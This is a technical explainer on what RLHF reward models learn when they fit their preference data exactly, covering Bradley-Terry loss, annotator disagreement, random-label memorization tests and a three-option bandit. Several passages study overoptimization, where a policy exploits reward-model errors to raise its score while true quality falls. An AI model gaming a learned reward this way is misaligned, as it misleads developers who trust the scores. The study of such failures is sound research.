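# What reward models represent after they perfectly fit their preference data

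## How reward models are trained, and what an exact fit leaves open

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The reward model learns to score the better one higher, and a language model then learns to write responses that earn high scores. Annotators compare responses because grading them is harder. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an annotator may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

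A network with billions of parameters can, in principle, rank every pair in its training data the way the annotators did. But many scoring functions rank those pairs the same way. The one that training produces depends on the loss function, the optimizer, the layer that outputs the score, and the pretrained network the reward model is built on.

### From comparisons to scores

Each training item, called a comparison, consists of a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected response. The score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one is the score gap, written Δ below. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, turns the gap into a probability:

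P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Using the S-shaped logistic function σ to convert gaps into probabilities relies on an assumption about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state it in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a true utility, each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Gaussian biases would give a slightly different curve.

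To train the network, developers minimize the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The loss falls as the gap grows but doesn't reach zero at any finite gap. It is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so training always pushes the gaps wider, though the push becomes vanishingly small.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the usual architecture as a pretrained language model with a new linear layer on top. The network takes the prompt and response together as input, and the linear layer turns the hidden state at the last token (the network's internal summary of the text so far) into a single number. This is called an explicit reward model.

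Next comes the reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy and written π, starts from a reference model π₀. It learns to maximize

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting one, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

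Each response y has its old probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), where r(x, y) is its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 1, a score gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 7, and a gap of 20 multiplies them by nearly 500 million.

Solving the same formula for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' scores. A language model paired with a reference model therefore defines a score, the scaled log-ratio of their probabilities, which makes it an implicit reward model. Direct preference optimization trains this model on comparisons, without a separate reward network.

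### Ranking, loss and calibration

"Perfect fit" can mean several things. From here on, an exact fit means that the model ranks every training comparison as labelled, so every gap is positive. Near-zero loss also requires the gaps to be large. Calibration means that σ(Δ) equals the share of people who would prefer the chosen response.

An exact fit puts near-zero loss within reach. Take a model whose smallest gap is 0.1, where the loss is 0.64. Multiply all its scores by 100, which in an explicit reward model only means multiplying the weights of the last layer. The smallest gap is now 10, the loss there is about 0.00005, and no pair has changed its order. A still larger factor gets as close to zero as one likes. (A model that confines its scores to a fixed interval is an exception, since its gaps have a ceiling.)

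When people disagree, calibration conflicts with near-zero training loss. Suppose four people in five prefer one answer. The calibrated reward gap is log 4, about 1.39, and the average loss over many voters is then 0.50, the minimum possible. A model with near-zero loss on its training labels has to predict close to 100% for each labeled preference. Calibration also conflicts with exact fit, though less directly. Out of 1,000 such pairs with one label each, about 200 labels will record the minority view. To match them, an exactly fitted model has to rank those 200 pairs against the majority, whose preference a calibrated model would follow.

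With enough data the conflict goes away, because the labels then show the disagreement. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected logistic loss equals a constant plus a distance between the true preference rates and the predicted ones. If some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the true rates, minimizing this loss recovers those rates on every pair the data cover. In a synthetic test with 16 prompts and 16 responses, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points at 128 comparisons to 2.8 at 131,072. No model could have fit the larger dataset exactly, because each pair had more than sixty noisy labels on average and some were bound to contradict each other.

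The theorem holds for any distribution, including the one formed by the training set itself. When each pair has one label, the "true rate" in that distribution is 100% for whatever the annotator picked, and the loss drives the model towards 100%. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns against inferring such a rate from a pair recorded once. Adding a few more labels per pair only partly helps. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a true rate of 80% that can look like 100% in a small sample. At that rate, three randomly chosen annotators would all pick the majority answer about half the time.

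Annotators often disagree in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Most of the disagreements came from things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt, and comparatively few came from mistakes.

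The same team then trained Bradley-Terry reward models and tested them on held-out pairs. A model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the favoured response an average probability of 79% where annotators agreed and 66% where most of them had called a tie. Its predictions for pairs where annotators diverged were similar to those for pairs where they clearly agreed. Training on every individual vote lowered the averages to 67% and 58% but did not eliminate the overconfidence. It also made an exact fit impossible, since the same pair now appeared with opposite labels. Exact fit therefore cannot fully explain the overconfident scores.

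One remedy is to train on the share of annotators who preferred a response. This requires at least two independent judgments per pair, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets, different annotators rate different subsets of responses.

### Why the data rarely force an error

Preference data are separable if some function in the model class scores the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison. A table that gives each response its own score can do this exactly when the preferences contain no cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any set of scores gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

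Preference datasets rarely contain such circles, because most responses appear only once. Sun and colleagues describe the typical case as N responses and N/2 comparisons. Each response then appears in only one comparison, so a table of scores can satisfy each comparison without affecting any other. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. The classical requirement for estimating N separate scores is at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward modelling has far fewer, so it has to rely on the network to carry information from one response to another.

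Other data collection practices also help. Majority voting replaces contradictory labels on a pair with one label, and the original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement. When annotators rank several responses at once, as they did for OpenAI's early RLHF models, the comparisons derived from one ranking cannot form a cycle. Other preference data does contain cycles. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) attributes most cycles to noise and reports that removing them improved results on several tasks.

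Comparisons determine the Bradley-Terry scores of a fixed set of items, up to a shared constant, only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, a condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) cites from the statistics literature. In a strongly connected graph, one can follow the arrows from any item to any other and back again. Such a route is a cycle, and a cycle rules out an exact fit. So for a plain table of scores, data that permit an exact fit never determine the scores.

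A network is more constrained than a table because it has to give different responses different internal representations, and a single set of final weights has to order all the pairs. Even when the data are separable, training may not reach an exact fit. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models underfit labels that look certain.

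### What the inequalities leave open

To fit n comparisons exactly, a reward model only has to satisfy n inequalities, each requiring the preferred response to score higher than the other. For example, if annotators preferred response A to B on one prompt and C to D on another, all four scoring functions below satisfy both labels.

| Scoring function | A | B | C | D | Gap A−B | Gap C−D | Average loss |
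|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Shifted | 101 | 99 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Stretched | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| Lopsided | 10 | −10 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.299 |

The even and shifted functions differ by a prompt offset, a constant added to all scores for one prompt. Subtracting one score from another cancels the offset, so no number of comparisons within a prompt can reveal it. Whether a score of 99 marks a good or bad answer depends on the prompt, and here it belongs to a rejected response. The stretched function multiplies the even one by ten, which changes only the overall scale. In the lopsided function, the gaps differ in size, so A beats B by a wide margin while C barely beats D. The logistic loss distinguishes some of these functions and is lower when gaps are larger. But swapping the two gaps in the last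 row, so that C wins by the wide margin and A barely wins, leaves the average loss at 0.299.

A preference label records which response the rater chose, but not how much better it was or why. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where the chosen answer is cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits a caveat. We can't tell from the label how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers.

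An exact fit doesn't constrain the score of a response that nobody compared, or the order between responses from separate comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, uses a preference dataset with 600 responses to each prompt, arranged in 300 disjoint pairs. The labels identify 300 losers per prompt but not the best of the 300 winners, which a developer who wants the top response needs to know. By contrast, 276 comparisons are enough to match each of 24 responses against every other, which gives their complete order if the labels are free of noise.

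How much this freedom matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best response. This is correct when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but not in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the policy depends on the exponential of the score. Doubling every score has the same effect there as halving β, so a developer can correct the overall scale by tuning β, but not uneven gaps between scores. If C and D start out equally likely and β = 1, the lopsided function gives C 55% of their combined probability, while the stretched function gives it practically all. The prompt offset does not affect the exact solution, because Z(x) absorbs it.

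The labels can still shape scores far from the training pairs, because a network shares its weights across all responses. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear layer on fixed representations from one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets in turn. On a common test set the accuracy ran from 74% for HH-RLHF, a dataset weighted towards safety, to 82% for UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the test prompts. The network and the training method were the same each time, so the difference came from the comparisons. (Held-out accuracy does not show whether any of the four fits was exact, and 10,000 comparisons outnumber the 4,096 dimensions of the representation, so separability was not automatic.)

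### Implicit regularization and overoptimization

Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some exact fits rather than others, even though no penalty term in the loss favours them. In least-squares regression with more parameters than data points, for example, infinitely many solutions have zero error, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. When a linear score is fitted to comparisons, the counterpart is the maximum-margin direction, which is the weight vector of a given norm that makes the smallest score gap between preferred and rejected options as large as possible. Zhao shows why the choice of fit matters using networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. A network that memorizes the training sums and one that learns the rule both make no training errors, but only the second can solve sums it has not seen. The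 theory is incomplete for deep networks, and Zhao presents the idea that training drifts towards the simpler solution as a schematic mechanism, not a general theorem.

Overoptimization occurs when further optimizing a policy raises its learned score but lowers its true quality. Researchers usually measure it with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgment. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, then grades the policy optimized against the smaller one. Using this method in 2023, Gao and colleagues found that true quality first grows like the square root of the KL divergence and later declines. Aouad and colleagues also consider the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can grow no faster than the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, so going from a thousand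 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. This ceiling applies however the reward model was fitted, exactly or not. It rests on the strong simplifying assumption that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a response nobody compared is on average no better than a random one. Real networks generalize and can do better than that, but they can also misjudge the responses nobody compared, and optimizing a policy for high scores will tend to exploit those errors.

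When a reward model fits its comparisons exactly, the human labels determine how it orders every training pair and any responses connected by a chain of comparisons (if A beat B and B beat C, the model scores A above C). The points above suggest that the rest of its outputs come from the training procedure and not from human judgment, but whether the labels determine anything more has to be checked case by case, starting with whether the model reached an exact fit at all.

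## Random labels and repeated epochs: do real reward models reach an exact fit?

Reward models are usually trained for a single pass through the data, called an epoch, which gives them little chance to memorize it. The practice goes back at least to OpenAI's early RLHF models. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that with several epochs the reward model quickly overfit and its validation loss (the loss on held-out comparisons) got visibly worse. In 2024, Banghua Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting after one to two epochs. Even in one epoch, InstructGPT's reward model saw the same responses more than once, because annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses give 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them.

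The one-epoch rule has since loosened. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, also reports training reward models with various settings, and eight of the best eighteen were trained for two epochs. The second epoch did not inherently harm language models trained against these reward models. Validation loss may also be a poor guide to when to stop. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small reward models trained for five epochs differed slightly in validation loss, and the one with the highest loss avoided overoptimization while others with lower losses did not.

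Validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because loss depends on the size of the score gaps and accuracy depends only on their sign. A held-out pair with a gap of −1 contributes a loss of 1.31. If more training stretches the gap to −10, the loss rises to 10, but accuracy doesn't change because the pair was already ranked wrongly. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) includes a run where both measures got worse. Its ordinary DPO baseline, an implicit reward model with half a billion parameters, was trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, its training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114, while its test loss rose from 0.682 to 0.734 and its test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. By the eighth epoch, its test loss was worse than the 0.693 (log 2) it would have got by giving every pair a gap of zero, although it still ranked more than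 half the pairs correctly.

Each misranked pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so with an average training loss of 0.114, the model can misrank at most 16.5% of the pairs. Since 20% of the labels were wrong, the model must have learned some of the wrong ones.

### A collapse on the second epoch, and no collapse after five

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model of the same name, says that the company's reward models memorized heavily, which caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore split training into two stages. The first made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples and a much lower learning rate.

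Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B reward models on three datasets, which ranged from about 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons. For the models they actually used, they stopped training when held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. When they continued to five epochs to analyze training, accuracy did not fall significantly.

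Several things could explain the difference, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them, restricting how far the network can change. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) supports this explanation. The validation loss of its LoRA reward models levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in a third, but its models with all weights trainable were trained for only one epoch because they overfit more easily. Learning rates are harder to compare. Cohere's first stage peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the rate in the Llama experiments, but its batch size was 1,024 rather than an effective four, so Cohere made far fewer updates per example.

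How closely a reward model fits also depends on the data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the training loss of a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences fell rapidly to zero, and the model learned surface patterns. Singhal and colleagues' data seem to have been much harder to fit. They averaged each training pair's score gap over the second to fifth epochs. Most averages were close to zero, and some were strongly negative, mostly where the annotators had preferred the shorter response and the model confidently favoured the longer one.

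These gaps are probably the best clue. After five epochs, the model still had many near-zero gaps and some large negative ones on its own training data, so it was far from an exact fit. It had memorized too little for memorization to hurt its accuracy much, whereas Cohere reports that its models had memorized a lot. The number of epochs is therefore a bad proxy for exact fit, and one has to look at the training loss or training accuracy instead.

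### A test with coin-flip labels

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested memorization directly by assigning the "chosen" label at random within pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a model can lower its training loss substantially only by memorizing individual pairs. The method comes from Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that image classifiers can fit random labels.

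The experiment compared an explicit and an implicit reward model. Both started from the same fine-tuned copy of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, and both trained for three epochs with a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the same optimizer. Both losses also included a factor β:

loss = −log σ(β · gap).

The factor β, written here outside the gap, scales the implicit model's log-ratios, and the researchers applied it to the explicit model too. They ran the implicit model with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the explicit model with those values and 1. They left the original annotators' validation labels unchanged.

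At every value of β, the implicit model's training loss fell close to zero, while the explicit model's stayed near 0.693, the loss from guessing. On the validation set, the explicit model's loss also stayed near that level, but the implicit model's rose substantially. Memorizing random labels had made the implicit model confident about new pairs for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

Implicit reward models reach an exact fit on ordinary labels too. *Zephyr* (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. The chat model reached perfect training accuracy after one epoch. The strongest version was trained for three epochs, and the overfitting did not harm its results on two chat benchmarks.

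### Too few functions, or too little training?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai read their result as evidence that the explicit model can represent fewer preference functions. They also compare the models' output layers. Pythia-1.4B has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so the explicit model's linear layer has about 2,000 weights and the implicit model's output layer has about 103 million. The implicit score is also a sum of log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so training can adjust it at many points. They consider a full mathematical comparison of the two classes intractable and offer the parameter count and the experiment as evidence instead.

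But the parameter count leaves out the underlying network, which has over a billion weights in both models. If training can change those weights, it can move the hidden states until a single linear layer separates them, so a small output layer does not imply a small class of functions.

Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear rule with d weights can typically fit random labels on up to about 2d examples in general position. A linear layer with 2,048 weights on frozen hidden states could therefore fit roughly 4,100 comparisons. The main controlled experiments in the coin-flip paper used 4,700 training prompts. If the coin-flip test used that subset, training the linear layer alone should have allowed a training loss far below 0.693, but three epochs came to only about 220 updates. If the test used all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, three epochs would have been about 7,500 updates. The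 linear layer alone could then barely improve on guessing, so nearly all the memorization would have to come from changes to the hidden states.

Using the same learning rate does not equalize the speed of learning either. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one small gradient step on a comparison changes the score of some other response when the hidden states are frozen. For an explicit model with learning rate η, the change is

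η · (1 − σ(gap)) · ⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩,

where h is the hidden state of that other response, and h⁺ and h⁻ are those of the chosen and rejected responses. This contains a single inner product. The corresponding formula for an implicit model adds up one term for every pairing of a token in the other response with a token in the chosen one, and subtracts a similar sum for the rejected one. With responses of 100 tokens, each sum has 10,000 terms. Many of them are small or cancel, but the score can still move much further in one step. (The same token-level terms make the two kinds of model generalize differently.)

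The factor β could widen the difference. The loss on a pair falls to 0.01 only when β times the gap reaches 4.6, which at β = 0.05 means a gap of 92. An implicit model can reach that by adding up less than one unit per token over a 100-token response, while an explicit model has to produce it with one linear layer. But β can't be the whole explanation. At β = 1 the explicit model needed a gap of only 4.6 and its loss still did not move, which is the strongest evidence for the paper's interpretation.

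Other experiments suggest that explicit models are able to fit their data. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on Pythia-1B, a smaller relative of the model in the coin-flip test, to tell whether a sequence of vertices forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex of a graph once and returns to the start. Both models reached perfect training accuracy, and the explicit one got 98% on new graphs. Both also fit a simpler dataset in which the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Because these labels followed a rule, neither experiment shows that an explicit model can memorize noise, but they do show that it can fit its data exactly with a single output. Cohere's account of heavy memorization also suggests this.

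Benchmark accuracy can't show whether a reward model has fit random labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports near-chance benchmark accuracy after five epochs on fully random labels, but that result would be expected whether the model had memorized the labels or ignored them. A better test would train an explicit reward model on 1,000 comparisons labeled by coin flip, trying several learning rates and continuing until the loss stopped falling. The linear layer alone could fit these labels if it had more weights than there were comparisons and the differences between hidden states were linearly independent. If the loss still stayed at 0.693 under those conditions, the obstacle would be optimization, not the range of functions the model can represent.

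For now, too little training seems the more likely explanation. The coin-flip test shows that an implicit model memorizes much faster than an explicit one under one shared training recipe, and the paper's own summary, which refers to a "matched training setup", is close to that. The test does not show that a fully trained explicit model is unable to memorize.

### What remains when the labels carry no information

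*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studies what happens to explicit reward models as labels become less reliable. An experiment with 50 annotators gave one reason to expect unreliable labels. After some choices, the interface showed annotators the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they did not notice in 91% of 200 such trials.

Wu then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. The reward models were based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu trained each for one epoch, with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

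The average score gap shrank quickly. In Wu's fitted curves, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the gap for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy fell more slowly. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, before dropping to chance at 50%. The clean model was only about 17 points above chance, so the loss at 30% corruption was about a quarter of that advantage, and Wu's description of accuracy as virtually unchanged is too strong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found a similar pattern across several datasets and model sizes: accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

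A calibrated model would behave much like this. In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer one response, and the calibrated gap is 1.39. If a quarter of the labels are swapped at random, that response wins only 65% of the time, and the calibrated gap falls to 0.62. The same response remains the favourite at any corruption below 50%, so accuracy falls only because noisier data are harder to learn from. Whatever the true preference rate, a calibrated model's gap at least halves by 25% corruption. DeBERTa's gap had halved by then but Gemma's had not, which suggests that Gemma stayed more confident than its noisy labels justified, at least compared with the version trained on clean labels.

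At 50% corruption every label is random, and the calibrated gap is zero for every pair. The trained scores were close to zero but not identical, and longer responses tended to score higher, with a rank correlation between length and score of 0.39. Wu describes the scores as "ordered by length", but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranks. Wu also contrasts this figure with 0.16 for the clean model, but the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, so the two are not comparable. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% corruption and fell to 0.15 at 50%, whereas the rank correlation was highest at 50%.

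The swapped labels could have taught the model to prefer long responses only through chance imbalances in which labels were swapped. The preference could also come from the pretrained network, whose hidden states may carry information about length, or from the random starting weights of the output layer. If chance imbalances or the starting weights were the cause, models trained with some seeds should prefer short responses instead. A preference for long responses that persisted across seeds would suggest that it came from the pretrained network or the training procedure.

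Small differences like these can still decide which response a developer gets. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the one it scored highest. The model trained on pure noise picked responses that the clean reward model scored no higher than random ones. Its own scores for its picks still rose as the number of responses to choose from grew. The highest of 64 unequal scores is on average higher than the highest of eight, whatever the scores are based on, so this rise is no evidence that the model learned anything from the labels.

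Both experiments used coin-flip labels on HH-RLHF, but they produced score gaps of very different sizes. The share of test pairs that Wu's DeBERTa models ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to practically zero, and confident errors did not become more common. After three epochs, the implicit model in the other experiment had large gaps on its training pairs and a validation loss well above that of random guessing. When labels carry no information, a lightly trained explicit model gives the two responses in a pair nearly equal scores, while an exactly fitted model produces large gaps whose signs on new pairs are unrelated to human preferences.

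### Which reward models the exact-fit theory describes

The theory of exact fits applies directly to implicit reward models trained with DPO until they rank all their training comparisons correctly, as Zephyr did after one epoch. It also applies to explicit reward models trained on labels that follow a learnable rule, and to linear layers trained to convergence on frozen hidden states when the comparisons are separable.

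For an explicit reward model trained for one epoch on noisy human comparisons, the theory predicts only the limit that the scores would approach if training continued and the network could fit every label. Wu's models and the Llama models of Singhal and colleagues were far from that limit, and the scores of such models also depend on when training stopped. LoRA may make the limit unreachable because it restricts how the weights can change.

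With soft labels, the loss on each comparison is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. Cohere trains with a target probability of 0.999 for its most reliable comparisons and 0.5 for ties. That gap is log 999, or about 6.9, for a target of 0.999 and zero for a tie. The labels therefore determine the size of the gaps as well as their sign, and a model that fits its targets perfectly can't lower the loss further by scaling up its scores.

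## A bandit with three options: one comparison can produce an infinite score

Even a reward model that consists of three numbers can go badly wrong. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces reward modelling to a bandit, a problem in which someone chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. The options stand for responses to one prompt, and the reward model is a table with one score per option.

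Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. They compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, compare options 1 and 3 once, and never compare options 2 and 3. Option 1's reward is 1 higher than option 3's, so it wins their single comparison with probability σ(1) = e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and loses with probability about 0.27.

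Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimizing the logistic loss. Option 1 will win about 731 of its thousand comparisons with option 2. The loss on these comparisons is lowest when σ(gap) equals the share of wins, which gives a gap of log(731/269), or 1.00. Another sample of the same size would typically move the estimate by about 0.07.

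The single comparison between options 1 and 3 has no such balance. Let d be the score of option 1 minus the score of option 3. If option 1 wins, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as d grows, so the best d is plus infinity. If option 3 wins, the loss is log(1 + e^d), and the best d is minus infinity. The other thousand comparisons don't limit d, because the table can change option 3's score without changing the gap between options 1 and 2.

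| Pair | True chance that the first option wins | Fitted chance if option 1 won the single comparison | Fitted chance if option 3 won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 73% | about 73% | about 73% |
| 1 against 3 | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 against 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Options 2 and 3 are equally good and nobody compared them, yet the fitted model is certain that one is better. If the scores of options 1 and 3 differ by an infinite amount, so do the scores of options 2 and 3, because the scores of options 1 and 2 differ by only one point.

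After an upset, a policy that maximizes the score picks option 3 and earns a true reward of 0. A KL penalty doesn't help in this limit, because an infinite score outweighs any finite penalty for moving away from the reference model. When option 1 wins, the policy picks the right option, but the reward model is still overconfident.

The model can't fit all the data exactly here, because the thousand labels on options 1 and 2 contradict each other. It fits only the lone comparison exactly. Doing so barely changes the average training loss, which settles at about 0.58. Moving d from zero to infinity lowers that loss by only 0.0007.

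### When scores are finite

Comparisons determine a table's scores only if the graph of results, with an arrow from each winner to each loser, is strongly connected. This means that however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit this condition to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957).

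Suppose group A never lost to group B. Raising every score in A by the same amount doesn't change the gaps within either group, and it raises A's scores relative to B's, which agrees with any comparisons between them. The loss never rises, so no finite set of scores is the unique best. If each group has beaten the other, moving their scores far enough apart makes some observed result very improbable, which raises the loss. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, note that this condition fails either because nobody compared a group with the rest or because nobody preferred it to the rest. They suggest analysing such groups separately.

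*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) turns this into a procedure for individual pairs. If arrows lead both from A to B and from B to A, perhaps through other options, the fitted probability that A beats B is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from A to B, the fitted probability is 1. If no route exists in either direction, the data allow any probability.

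Statisticians call the data completely separated when no two options have routes both ways. Every observed result then gets a fitted probability of 1, and a table can fit the data exactly. In quasi-complete separation, some pairs of options have routes both ways and others don't, so some gaps are finite and others are infinite. The bandit's data are quasi-completely separated because options 1 and 2 have beaten each other, but the single arrow between options 1 and 3 has no return route.

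Most language-model preference data are completely separated, because their graph consists largely of isolated arrows. Fitting a table of scores to these data would make the gap in every labelled pair infinite. If the true gap were 1 in every pair, 27% of these infinite gaps would have the wrong sign. Ranking several responses at once adds arrows but no paths back, so the gaps are still infinite.

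Collecting more comparisons elsewhere doesn't help an isolated pair. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) treat each comparison as an electrical resistor joining two options. They prove that in large, well-connected graphs, the error in a score gap is at most the square root of the resistance between the two options (times a logarithmic factor), plus a term that depends on how well the whole graph is connected. The bandit's graph is much too poorly connected for the theorem to apply, but its resistances can still be calculated. If each resistor is one ohm, the resistance is a thousandth of an ohm between options 1 and 2, and one ohm between options 1 and 3. Two responses that annotators compared once, and only with each other, stay one ohm apart however large the dataset becomes.

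Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a penalty on large scores always gives a finite answer. But with only one comparison, the label determines only which option scores higher, and the penalty determines the size of the gap. Adding half the squared gap to the loss gives a gap of 0.40, and a penalty one tenth as strong gives 1.63.

### How often the wrong option wins

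The example fixes in advance how many times each pair is compared. For Theorem 2.2, Zhu and colleagues instead draw the pairs at random, so that each of n comparisons is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise between options 1 and 2. They prove that for any n above 500, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 comes from multiplying two probabilities. The probability that exactly one comparison involves option 3 is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and the probability that option 3 then wins it is above 0.26. Corollary 2.3 uses the same event to show that, with probability at least 0.09, a policy that takes the highest-scoring option loses a full point of true reward, the most possible in this bandit.

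The 9% leaves out datasets in which option 3 comes up two or three times and wins every time. Including them raises the probability to about 11%. In another 37% of datasets, option 3 never comes up, so its score is arbitrary. Only about 12% of datasets give finite scores to all three options. The problem gets worse with more options, because a policy is optimized for the highest score. With ten rare options, each compared once with option 1, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

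The outcomes described by the theorem and the corollary take very different amounts of training to reach. In the same example, we can assume option 3 won its comparison and run gradient descent on the average loss, starting from equal scores with a learning rate of 1. The gap between options 1 and 2 comes within 0.01 of its final value in about ten steps. Option 3 overtakes option 1 after about 600 steps, and its lead reaches 5 after about 100,000 steps. From then on, the lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

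The corollary requires only that one option's score overtake another's. The theorem also requires an enormous lead, because the rare pair makes up just one in n of the new comparisons. With n = 1,000, even an excess loss of 0.1 requires a lead of about 138, which would take more than 10^60 steps. No actual training run would last that long, so choosing the wrong option is the more realistic danger.

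### Stopping after one step

When scores are equal, the model gives every result a 50% chance, so each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. After one gradient step over the whole dataset, an option's score is therefore proportional to its wins minus its losses (Theorem 3.1 in the same paper). In the bandit, after an upset, this difference is 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. The policy picks the right option, option 1, because option 3's single win has little effect among a thousand comparisons.

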